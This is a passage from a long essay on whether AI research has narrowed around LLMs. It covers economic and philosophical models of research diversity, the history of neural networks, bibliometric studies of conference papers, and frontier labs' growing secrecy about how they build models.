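In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its effort and whether selfish scientists would divide it that way. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, either by using X-ray images or by guessing and building toy models. X-ray images give each chemist a better chance of success, so if each picks the better method, they all use X-ray images. The community then fails if only the toy models would have worked.

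Suppose a field has 100 researchers. If *n* of them work on method A, it succeeds with probability 0.9*n*/(*n* + 20). If *m* work on method B, it succeeds with probability 0.5*m*/(*m* + 10). The two outcomes are independent, and the field needs only one success. With equal numbers of three or more researchers on each, method A is more likely to succeed. But both methods have diminishing returns, so the hundredth person on A adds very little.

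| | On A | On B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 100 | 0 | 75% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Best possible split | 76 | 24 | 71% | 35% | 81.4% |
| Researchers seek credit | 64 | 36 | 69% | 39% | 80.9% |

In the last row, everyone on a successful method shares the credit equally. With all 100 people on A, each person's expected share is 0.75%. The first person to switch to B would have a 4.5% chance of succeeding and getting all the credit, so their expected share would be six times larger. People keep switching until nobody would gain by moving, which happens when 36 people are on B. That is slightly too many, but the field does almost as well as it could.

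So a crowded, competitive field doesn't necessarily neglect alternative approaches. Researchers who want fame can even spread out across methods better than researchers who impartially choose the method they think is best. The desire for fame is part of why Sutskever, Silver and LeCun left large companies to start their own, although they clearly also believe in their ideas.

#### Methods that need a critical mass

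The result depends on one person being able to make useful progress alone. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve very little until enough people work on them. Suppose B is like this, and its chance of success for up to 30 people is:

0.5 × [3(*m*/30)² − 2(*m*/30)³]

This curve starts almost flat, rises steeply, and stays at 50% from 30 people onward. The best split now gives the field an 85% chance of success. But if everyone starts on A, the first person to leave has only a 0.16% chance of succeeding, compared with a 0.75% share from staying, so nobody leaves and the field's chance remains at 75%.

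The field can leave this position only if a group switches together. Five people who switched would still do very slightly worse than before, but six would do better, and others would then gain by joining them. The field would settle with about 43 people on B and an 83% chance of success. Kitcher therefore saw some value in powerful laboratory heads, because a director who switches approach can take the whole laboratory along.

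Modern AI probably looks more like this second case. A lone researcher can propose a world model but would struggle to collect the robot data, train the model and test it on real robot arms. LeCun's company, with its billion dollars, can do all of this, so it is the kind of group Kitcher had in mind.

### How early luck becomes lock-in

Kitcher's researchers compete for credit, so a method becomes less attractive as more of them adopt it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied the opposite case, in which a technology gets better as more people use it. He called this increasing returns. For example, engineers improve an engine by learning from the cars that already use it. The numbers below come from the paper's better-known 1989 version, as Douglas Puffert presents it in *Path Dependence*.

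In the simplest model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person gets a payoff of 10 from their preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier person who chose the same one.

At first people choose their favourites, so each choice is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. But once A is more than 20 ahead, even people who prefer B get more from A. From then on everybody chooses A and the lead only grows, which is called lock-in. With these numbers, lock-in takes roughly 400 people on average, and A and B are equally likely to win. An observer who knew everybody's preferences, but not the order in which people would arrive, still couldn't predict the winner.

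Neither technology is better overall in this example, so lock-in does little harm. Arthur's second example has a clear loser. All the adopters are alike, A is better at the start, and B improves faster:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person takes A, because 10 is more than 4. That makes A slightly better, so the second person and everyone after them take it too. The first 100 people get a total of 1,495, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

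Someone could fix this by paying early adopters to choose B until it became the better choice. At the beginning, this would mean paying about 20 people a total of 63. After 90 people have chosen A, it would mean paying about 50 people a total of roughly 380. This is why Arthur thought timing was so important and warned that a small subsidy for a technology that has fallen behind may achieve nothing.

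#### Could somebody profit by breaking the lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a bad outcome like this is also a business opportunity. As Puffert explains, they argued that the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price once enough people used it. If nobody does, switching may cost more than it is worth. They also disputed the most famous supposed example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found that the rival Dvorak layout was at most a few per cent more efficient.

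Puffert replied that people often can't see the future payoffs. A business can profit from rescuing B only if it knows that B will improve faster than A, and nobody may know this about a new technology until long after the choice. The business may also fail to profit if anyone can use B, as with the technologies in Arthur's model. Basic ideas in AI are often like this. Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI made the most famous product from it. An investor who pays to prove that a new approach works may find that larger companies copy it within months, which is one reason a start-up might keep its methods secret.

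#### How well does this fit LLMs?

LLMs have increasing returns through most of the channels already described. More users bring in money for better chips, better chips make bigger models affordable, and more researchers produce more tools. LLMs resemble Arthur's second example more than his first, because they became popular more by being better at many tasks early on than by luck. Nobody knows whether one of the alternatives would improve faster with as many adopters.

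With increasing returns, a technology improves as more people adopt it, so it can come to work best because the field chose it. Arthur's work therefore weakens the argument, often made by defenders of LLMs, that the field converged on them because they worked best. It implies that popularity is a poor guide to what the alternatives could have become, but it is not evidence that another approach is better.

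In some ways researchers are freer than Arthur's adopters, because they can change their minds and much of what they learn on one approach is useful for another. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption eventually level off. If extra scale stops improving LLMs much, the reward for trying something else rises without anyone planning it. Sutskever expected something like this when he said the age of scaling was ending.

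### Why companies underinvest in what pays off later

An alternative to LLMs might be useless as a product today and essential in ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in a 2012 book chapter, *Diversity and Technological Progress*, that markets give people too little reason to work on a technology before there is demand for it, even if they know the demand will come. His main example is petrol and electric cars.

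In Acemoglu's simplest example, a scientist spends a share *x* of working time on the technology that people use now and the rest on an alternative. The chance of improving a technology is *h*, which rises with the time spent on it. With probability *p*, the alternative replaces the current technology in the next period. With probability *v*, somebody else improves on the scientist's work before then and takes all the profit. Leaving out a constant, the scientist expects to earn:

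*h*(*x*) × [1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)] + *h*(1 − *x*) × *p*(1 − *v*)

The 1 in the first bracket represents money the scientist makes immediately. Work on the alternative earns nothing until the next period, and then only if nobody has overtaken it. As *v* approaches 1, the last term disappears and the scientist puts all their time into the current technology. Society would still benefit from work on the alternative, because whoever overtakes the scientist builds on that work.

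For instance, suppose that *p* is one half, that *h* is proportional to the square root of the time spent, and that each improvement raises quality by 20%. If *v* is also one half, the scientist spends about 4% of the time on the alternative, while the best share for society is about 11%. If *v* is 0.9, the scientist's share falls to 0.2%, while the best share for society rises to 12%. This gap is wider in fields that move faster, and AI moves very fast.

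How much this matters for AGI depends on *p*. Chollet thinks something other than today's LLMs will almost certainly have to take over, so for him the neglect is serious. Someone who expects LLMs to reach AGI would put *p* close to zero and see little reason to work on the alternative. Acemoglu's model can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that companies could neglect alternatives even if their managers agreed with Chollet.

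The model fits a company that sells products better than it fits a university, where a researcher can get credit for an idea long before anyone uses it. Investors can also sell their shares in a start-up before it has any customers. Acemoglu expects some of the gap to close because researchers differ in their skills, beliefs and tastes. A scientist who likes the unpopular technology, or is more optimistic about it than others, will work on it for a lower reward. By this reasoning, when companies hire many professors, they do more harm if those professors were working on something for their own reasons.

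### When everybody sees the same results

Researchers can also abandon a good idea because of bad luck in early tests. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. He had used a stain that makes the relevant bacterium hard to see. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. About 30 years later, a doctor named Barry Marshall helped revive it by infecting himself with the bacterium, and he and his colleague Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

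The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a simulated research community to study how one approach can crowd out others. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes one version of the simulation. Doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is better or worse. In each round, every doctor uses the drug that currently looks better, then revises their beliefs based on the results of everyone in contact with them. If all the doctors give up on the new drug, nobody collects more evidence about it, so the mistake is permanent.

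Zollman found that groups in which everyone shared results with everyone else agreed faster but were wrong more often, because a run of unlucky results reached the whole group at once. When the doctors heard only from their two neighbours in a ring, some usually kept using the new drug long enough to learn that it was better. Zollman concluded that a community benefits from transient diversity, meaning that people should disagree for a while and then agree once the evidence is good. Stubborn researchers can produce the same benefit.

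This is awkward for Chollet, who complained about both secrecy and conformity. In Zollman's model, sharing less information can prevent conformity.

But Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with up to 100 researchers and with larger differences between the two options. They found that sharing less helped only if there were few researchers, little data in each round and a very small difference to detect. Otherwise it slowed everybody down. AI has many researchers and a great deal of data on what current systems can do, so the model gives little support to secrecy about those capabilities. The question of which approach could eventually reach AGI is closer to Zollman's difficult case, because the evidence is sparse and a few disappointing results can put people off for years.

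The kind of secrecy found in AI also doesn't help prevent one approach from crowding out others. Everyone could see that ChatGPT was a success, so its example spread to the whole field, while the details that might have helped other researchers stayed private.

### Neural networks as the neglected alternative

For much of their history, neural networks were in the same position as the critics' favourite approaches are today. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from 1958, was an early network that multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added up the results and output 1 if the total exceeded a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such single-layer networks cannot do.

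The simplest example is a rule that outputs 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and a threshold *t*. Each input has to trigger the output by itself, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both be greater than *t*. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so *t* can't be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *t*, so whatever the weights are, the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

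A second layer solves the problem, but researchers had no widely known way to train one, and interest in neural networks fell sharply. The book was probably not the only cause, because much of the field was already working on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and symbols. Hooker dates the dominance of that approach to the 1960s.

Symbolic AI boomed commercially in the 1980s with expert systems, which programmers built by interviewing specialists, such as doctors or engineers, and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. Symbolic AI had many of the advantages that LLMs have now. Students learned its programming languages, companies sold computers designed to run them, and Japan started a large national project around logic programming. According to Hooker, most of the special-purpose AI computers built in that period favoured logic programming and were poorly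 suited to neural networks.

None of this saved expert systems once their results disappointed. The rules were expensive to maintain, and the systems failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market had collapsed by the early 1990s, which suggests that lock-in to one AI approach can end within a decade if that approach stops improving. The boom also hadn't entirely crowded out neural networks, which revived in the middle of it after researchers popularised backpropagation, the method that trains networks with several layers.

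But after the collapse, funders became wary of AI in general instead of moving their money to neural networks, and by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers preferred other statistical methods. This is a discouraging precedent for people who hope that a crash in LLM investment would free up resources for their own approach.

#### What kept the minority going

Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were the best-known members of a small group that kept working on neural networks until 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They were unusually confident in an unpopular idea, much like the stubborn researchers in Zollman's model and the optimists in Acemoglu's. Hinton and Bengio could continue because they had university posts. LeCun worked for years at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, where his group built a network that banks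 used to read cheques. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research also funded a small programme that brought the three together with other sympathetic scientists.

The decisive hardware for neural networks came from outside AI. Hooker describes several attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to build special chips for neural networks, which failed because there were too few customers to cover the cost. GPUs succeeded because millions of people wanted better video games. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

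#### Did the lean years delay deep learning?

Hooker calls the period before GPUs the "lost decades", because researchers had most of the necessary algorithms long before neural networks worked well. She dates backpropagation to 1963, and LeCun had combined it with the main design for image recognition by 1989.

Much of this wait was probably unavoidable because computers were too slow. Hooker says microprocessors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. At that rate, a network that took one week to train in 2010 would have taken 19 years on a processor from 1980. More funding for neural networks in the 1980s would have produced better ideas and more small successes, but probably nothing like AlexNet. AlexNet also trained on more than a million labelled photographs from a collection that first appeared in 2009.

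The effect of neglect in the later years is less certain. Researchers were running neural networks on GPUs by 2004, eight years before AlexNet. If the field had taken them seriously then, somebody might have collected the photographs sooner and trained a large network on them. Neglect in this period could plausibly have caused a delay of a few years, or about eight at most.

Hooker's argument does allow for a longer delay, because people's beliefs partly determined which hardware was built. If neural networks had been popular in 1985, some of the money that went into computers for logic programming could have gone into parallel chips for matrix multiplication. The chips would still have been slow by later standards, but the field might have reached the same point well before 2012.

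People can also easily learn too much from a neglected idea that eventually succeeded. Acemoglu cautions that even several cases where more variety would have helped do not prove that more variety was a good bet at the time. Neural networks are famous because they recovered from neglect, but many other ideas stayed neglected because they didn't work.

LeCun and other supporters of world models are in a better position today than neural network researchers were in 1990. They can rent suitable chips by the hour, and video is abundant, so if their approach works, they should be able to show it without waiting decades for the hardware. Program synthesis benefits less from those chips.

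## Has published AI research become narrower?

By most measures, published AI research has become narrower, but the narrowing started before LLMs were common and has not sped up since. At conferences on language research, LLM papers have replaced much of the other work. In the rest of AI, the amount of non-LLM work has mostly kept growing, though its share has fallen.

### How to measure diversity

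A field's diversity depends on its variety (how many areas people work on), its balance (how evenly they are spread over those areas) and the distance between the areas (how different they are). A field where people study fifty slightly different ways of training the same model has plenty of variety but little distance between its areas.

Shannon entropy combines variety and balance:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

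Here *p*ᵢ is the share of papers in area *i*. The entropy *H* is easier to understand as *e* to the power *H*, the effective number of areas. This is the number of equal-sized areas that would give the same entropy.

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, spread equally over ten areas. It then grows to 10,000 papers a year, of which 5,500 are on LLMs and 500 are on each of the other nine areas.

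| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on LLMs | 100 | 5,500 |
| Papers on each other area | 100 | 500 |
| Share of each other area | 10% | 5% |
| Entropy | 2.30 | 1.68 |
| Effective number of areas | 10 | 5.3 |

Every area other than LLMs has five times as many papers as before, yet the effective number of areas has nearly halved. Critics of LLMs are right that the other areas' shares of papers have fallen, and defenders are right that the number of papers in those areas has grown.

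Whether LLMs crowded out other research depends on what would have happened without them, which neither number measures. If the field would have grown to 10,000 papers anyway, spread equally, each area would have had 1,000, so LLMs reduced each of the others by half, to 500. If it would have grown to only 2,000, each area would have had 200, so the LLM boom added 300 papers to each of the others.

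The answer also depends on how finely an analyst divides the field. Splitting the 5,500 LLM papers into ten equal topics, such as reasoning, translation and safety, raises the effective number of areas from 5.3 to 19. The same papers then make the field look almost twice as diverse as it was at the start.

The Rao-Stirling index reduces this problem by including distance:

*RS* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ, summed over all pairs of different areas, counted in both orders

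The distance *d*ᵢⱼ runs from 0 for identical areas to 1 for completely different ones. The index is the average distance between the areas of two papers picked at random. If all the distances in the example are 1, the index falls from 0.90 to 0.68. Splitting LLMs into ten topics that are 0.1 apart raises the 0.68 only to 0.70.

The index also falls when areas become more alike. If the other nine areas all adopt LLMs and their distance from LLM research halves as a result, the index drops from 0.68 to 0.43 while entropy stays the same. Something like this happened when program search researchers began using LLMs to write the programs. The index's main weakness is that it relies on a judgment about how far apart two areas are, which researchers usually estimate from how often topics appear in the same papers.

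### The diversity of AI research stopped growing in about 2017

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) made the best-known attempt to measure this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, first released in 2020. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, usually before peer review. To find the AI papers, they started with about 89,000 in four AI categories, then added papers from other categories that used the same technical terms unusually often.

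Klinger and colleagues used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, to identify 750 topics. They dropped 193 that were mostly generic academic phrases or too short to interpret. They then calculated three measures of diversity for each year, with three versions of each. The measures were balance, the Rao-Stirling index, and one devised by the economist Martin Weitzman, which adds up the distances between topics but ignores how many papers each topic has.

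Balance and the Rao-Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, and then levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman metric also mostly grew, but flattened earlier. The results were broadly similar when the team used a different definition of AI, a different topic model, or the same number of papers from each year, though in some versions diversity fell towards the end.

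It is therefore uncertain whether AI research has become narrower. Klinger and colleagues mainly found that its diversity stopped growing, and by the two measures that count papers, the field was still more diverse in 2020 than in 2012. They also acknowledge that relative measures like these can understate the range of ideas in a field that is gaining people quickly.

In their data, computer vision and language, where deep learning worked best, took a growing share of research. Topics associated with symbolic methods lost share, as did statistical methods outside deep learning.

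#### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared repeated samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, and found that the company papers were less diverse on every metric. The result was much weaker when they compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each one published. On the balance and Rao-Stirling metrics, the gap was clearly different from zero in only three of twelve versions of the calculation. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organisations, but so were Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

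Companies concentrated on language, vision, search and recommendation, and the computing infrastructure for deep learning. They did relatively little research on symbolic and evolutionary methods, health, or ethics. But they did more reinforcement learning research than universities, so a company with a narrow research focus could still be investing in an approach that critics of LLMs favour.

Company papers were cited 26 times on average, against 14 for other papers, and a gap remained after adjusting for the year, the number of institutions and the topic. Klinger and colleagues suspect that this influence steers other researchers towards the companies' interests. They didn't test whether researchers who cite company papers, or work with companies, later change topics.

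Universities remained the largest source of papers in arXiv's main AI category from 2021 to 2025, as the annual total rose from 12,520 to 44,832 (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*). Companies and universities wrote far fewer papers together than they would have if authors had chosen collaborators at random. That should help universities keep their own research interests, but the study didn't measure topics, so it doesn't show whether they have.

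#### Why the date matters

The levelling-off in 2017 came five years before ChatGPT, when LLMs were still a small topic. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found only 503 papers on LLMs in 2019 across 77 leading computer science conferences. The more likely cause was the success of deep learning in general.

This weakens the case against OpenAI in particular. It also makes the study hard to use as evidence for LeCun's and Sutton's views, because world models and most modern reinforcement learning also use deep learning and so were part of the trend that displaced other methods. The study fits best with Marcus's complaint that the field gave up on symbolic AI too early.

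### LLM papers since 2022

Estimates of how much AI research is about LLMs range from about a tenth to more than three quarters, depending on the conference and on what counts as an LLM paper.

Xia and colleagues used a language model to identify LLM papers among 168,331 conference papers, based on their titles and abstracts. They found 1,595 in 2021, 2,027 in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024. These totals include work on older language models such as Google's BERT, so they were already high before ChatGPT. By 2024, LLMs accounted for more than 60% of papers at language conferences, around 20% at the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML), and about 10% at computer vision conferences.

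In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used keywords instead and looked at those three conferences plus the language conference ACL and the vision conference CVPR. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022, then rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, which was 19% of all papers at the five conferences that year.

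The highest estimates come from *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that LLM papers made up over 75% of papers at a group of mostly language conferences by late 2024, and just over 30% of papers in four arXiv categories. But these figures include any paper that mentioned LLMs in its abstract, even if it was mainly about something else. Among the arXiv categories, the share reached about 80% in language research but stayed below 20% in machine learning and computer vision.

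#### Did other research shrink?

Kostikova and colleagues also published the numbers needed to check whether other research shrank or only lost share. They first separated out every paper with at least one of 90 LLM-related keywords in its title or abstract. Subtracting those papers from the total leaves the following:

| | Papers with no LLM keyword, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Share with an LLM keyword, 2022 → 2024 |
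|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four arXiv categories | 46,916 | 52,818 | 57,945 | 11% → 32% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 951 | 1,322 | 1,586 | 13% → 30% |
| ACL (language) | 738 | 1,156 | 433 | 28% → 77% |
| EMNLP (language) | 852 | 930 | 429 | 38% → 81% |

On arXiv, the number of papers without an LLM keyword grew by 24% in two years, while their share fell from 89% to 68%. At ICLR, the number grew by two thirds. The pattern is the same as in the ten-area example, but less extreme.

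At the language conferences, by contrast, the number of papers without an LLM keyword fell by more than half between 2023 and 2024. This happened at both ACL, which published about as many papers in total as the year before, and EMNLP, which published slightly more. When a conference has a roughly fixed number of places, growth in a popular topic can leave fewer for other topics.

The keywords are broad and include words such as "benchmarking". A language model that checked the flagged papers judged that about a fifth did not mention LLMs, so the true numbers for other research are somewhat higher. Growth in arXiv papers without a keyword may have been ending. The first quarter of 2025 had about 14,100, slightly fewer than the average quarter of 2024, although one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

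#### What the language conferences lost

Khanbayov and Kurban report that the number of machine translation papers at ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. The number of papers on several narrower tasks levelled off or fell, including word-sense disambiguation, which means working out, for example, whether "bank" refers to a river or to money.

This is real displacement, but it does little to support Chollet's argument. LLMs do these tasks well, so there is less left to research, and hardly anyone thought word-sense disambiguation was an alternative route to AGI. Many of the researchers probably also kept working on the same problems and switched to using LLMs.

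Khanbayov and Kurban found that researchers kept publishing large numbers of papers in established areas such as optimisation at NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences. Work on diffusion models, another new method, which generates images by gradually removing noise, also grew despite the LLM boom, from almost no papers before 2021 to about 2,100 in 2025.

### Are papers becoming more alike?

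Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared papers directly, which avoided the problem of dividing a field into topics. They recorded how often each technical term appeared in the full text of each of about 440,000 computer science papers posted on arXiv between 2015 and 2025.

They then picked 100,000 random pairs of papers from each year and calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between the papers in each pair. The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no terms in common. For example, suppose the technical terms in one paper are half "transformer" and half "translation", and those in another are half "transformer" and half "robot arm". The distance between the two papers is about 0.71.

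The average distance between computer science papers fell by about 0.0019 a year until 2022 and by 0.0011 a year after that, or roughly 0.016 over the decade. That is a small change on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average is always close to 1 because two random papers share so few terms, and it hardly moved in mathematics and physics. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

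Computer science kept narrowing after 2022, but slightly more slowly. If hype about ChatGPT had caused the narrowing, it should have sped up. The slowdown was only just statistically significant when Bekkerman and colleagues compared technical terms, and it was not significant when they compared all words. The field probably kept narrowing at about the same rate as before, or a little more slowly.

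But the study covers all of computer science, and AI's share of it has been growing. Two AI papers have more terms in common than an AI paper and a paper on databases. The average distance would therefore fall as AI grew, even if AI research stayed just as varied.

Some of the fall could also come from the way people write papers. Most of the apparent rapid narrowing in health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard text such as licensing notices, and disappeared when the team filtered out 105 common phrases. They did not filter the computer science papers this way, and the share of those using the same five standard sections in the same order rose from 25% to 55%.

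### What happened to the alternatives?

The number of reinforcement learning papers has grown slightly faster than the field as a whole. At the five conferences they studied, Khanbayov and Kurban counted 138 papers on reinforcement learning in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025. Total papers grew about eightfold, so its share rose from 5.6% to 6.1%. Reinforcement learning papers increased faster in 2024 and 2025, and they think this may be because people were using the method to train LLMs. The count therefore doesn't measure how many researchers were working on the kind of agent Sutton wants.

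Research on world models is growing quickly from a very low base. The same five conferences had 4 papers with that keyword in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, which is still only 0.2% of the total. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which tracks how topics rise and fall, classes world models as an emerging area, while reinforcement learning and LLM agents are at their peak. The count of 40 is probably too low, because researchers can work on a JEPA and describe it as self-supervised learning or video prediction.

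None of these studies counts papers on program synthesis, planning or symbolic methods. Klinger and colleagues found that symbolic topics were losing share up to 2020, but a falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. In a field that has grown eightfold, an area can lose 87% of its share without any drop in the number of papers.

There are some signs that symbolic work continues. *CS-PaperSum* (2025) describes growing interest at NeurIPS and AAAI, another large AI conference, in combining deep learning with logical reasoning, but gives no numbers. AAAI (2026) gave one of its five main outstanding-paper awards to work on description logic, a formal language for defining concepts and how they relate. But the conference received 30,948 submissions, twice as many as the year before, so one award is weak evidence of how common such work is.

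This leaves Chollet with the least evidence about program synthesis, the approach he cares about most. Research on it might have shrunk, held steady or grown severalfold since ChatGPT, and a careful count of papers at the right conferences could show which with fairly little effort.

### What paper counts miss

Keywords are a crude way to classify research. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists the most common keywords that authors chose for that conference. "Large Language Models" appears 1,053 times, but four other versions, such as "LLM" and the lower-case "large language models", appear another 1,896 times. A search for only the most common version would find about a third of the total. Careful studies merge these spellings, but the same problem is harder to fix for program synthesis, which people also call program induction, inductive programming or code generation.

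Hybrids, such as LLMs that write programs, are a bigger problem when counting papers by approach. The alternatives to LLMs seem to be disappearing if an analyst counts all hybrid papers only as LLM research, and thriving if the analyst counts each paper under every approach it uses.

Which publications a study counts also affects the result. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) compared 150 topics and found that AI journals publish relatively more on fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conferences favour robotics and deep learning. Khanbayov and Kurban covered five conferences, leaving out the journals and the programming-language conferences where many program synthesis researchers publish, so their data would make these older methods look rarer than they are.

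A more basic problem is that papers on different topics can share one approach. Papers on LLMs in medicine, law and education cover three topics, but a critic such as LeCun would say they all follow one approach. A topic model could show AI research becoming more diverse even if every researcher used the same kind of model. To test the critics' claim properly, someone would need to classify papers by what the system learns from, how it learns and how it represents knowledge. Nobody appears to have done this on a large scale.

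Finally, each paper counts once, whether it describes a training run that cost millions or a weekend project like AlexNot. Companies own most of the computing power and, by Chollet's account, publish much less about their best models than they used to. If most of their unpublished work is on LLMs, AI research is narrower than its published papers. But the unpublished work could also include alternatives that these counts miss. Ndea said in 2025 that every frontier lab was starting to explore program synthesis.

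## What did frontier labs stop publishing, and why?

Frontier labs stopped publishing how they build their best language models. Most of the change came in 2023, most sharply with OpenAI's GPT-4 report that March. The labs still publish a lot of other work, including test results, safety research and scientific discoveries.

### Labs once shared their methods but kept many of their models

Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that four years earlier "everything was just openly shared". This is roughly right for papers. Google's 2017 transformer paper described the design well enough for others to rebuild it, and reported that the largest version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (about 175 billion parameters), the computation used, and the main sources of text.

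But labs were already withholding models. According to *ChatGPT* (2023), a review of the technology, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a version with 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, because it was worried about misuse. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. It did not offer GPT-3 for download, and sold access to it instead.

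Google treated its 2022 model PaLM similarly. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists PaLM's 540 billion parameters, its 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, the kinds of text, and about half a dozen changes to the usual design. It lists the licence as "closed source". Another lab with enough money could copy the method, but nobody outside Google could examine the model's internals.

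### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict text, then trained further using human feedback. OpenAI withheld nearly everything else about how it built the model, including its size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of compute, how it assembled the data, and the training method. It gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

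OpenAI did share one valuable research result. Shortly after training began, it forecast GPT-4's final prediction error using this curve:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *C* is the computation used in training, *L* is the error, and *c* is the error that would remain however much computation OpenAI used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and it predicted GPT-4's error very accurately. But OpenAI didn't publish the value of *C* for GPT-4. Its chart shows computation as a multiple of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 is at 1. Rivals could learn that scaling was still predictable, which was a strong reason to invest in it, but not how much computation GPT-4 had needed.

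Outsiders had to guess GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the chart to estimate that the model had about 17 trillion parameters. Leaks later that year, which OpenAI did not confirm, put the number closer to 1.8 trillion. If the leaks were right, the estimate was about ten times too high.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about testing. It disclosed that GPT-4's training data included part of the training set for GSM8K, the benchmark of school maths problems that Patel read from when interviewing Chollet. It also disclosed that parts of another benchmark had got into the data by mistake, and it left that benchmark out of its results. Chollet thinks models pass such tests by storing templates, and outsiders can only check this if they know what was in the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan,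 Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published late that year, found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. For assessing Chollet's argument about memorisation, that omission may matter more than the failure to disclose a model's size.

### Google closed up in steps

Google was already considering a similar change before the GPT-4 report came out. In a TIME interview published in January 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, said that its ethics board had discussed whether to publish Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to get a better model from the same amount of computation. The board worried that less scrupulous companies could use it to release more powerful models without safeguards. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". But in the interview Hassabis complained about "freeloaders", including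 nation states, that read the research without contributing any, and suggested that the industry's open culture might soon have to end.

Google's reports then became much less informative. Google published PaLM's size in April 2022 but withheld PaLM 2's in May 2023. The first Gemini report, that December, gave sizes only for the two small versions meant for phones. It named the chips and described a few features of the design, but nobody could have rebuilt Gemini from it. Knoop specifically complained to Patel that Google had not explained how Gemini handles very long inputs.

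On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher from the story: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

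Outright refusals to publish matter more than six-month delays, because a delayed paper still comes out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that researchers could not publish papers that revealed Gemini's secrets. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports scientists told the Financial Times that DeepMind had also held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models.

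This gives some support to Chollet's suspicion that labs hide results that make their models look bad. He had cited their unpublished attempts at ARC as an example, but gave no documents to support it. He also said that "people only publish positive results", an old complaint about science in general. Universities leave failed experiments unpublished too, though usually not to protect a product.

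In Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis said that some work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" because of commercial pressure. He called this a shame but understandable.

### What the labs still publish

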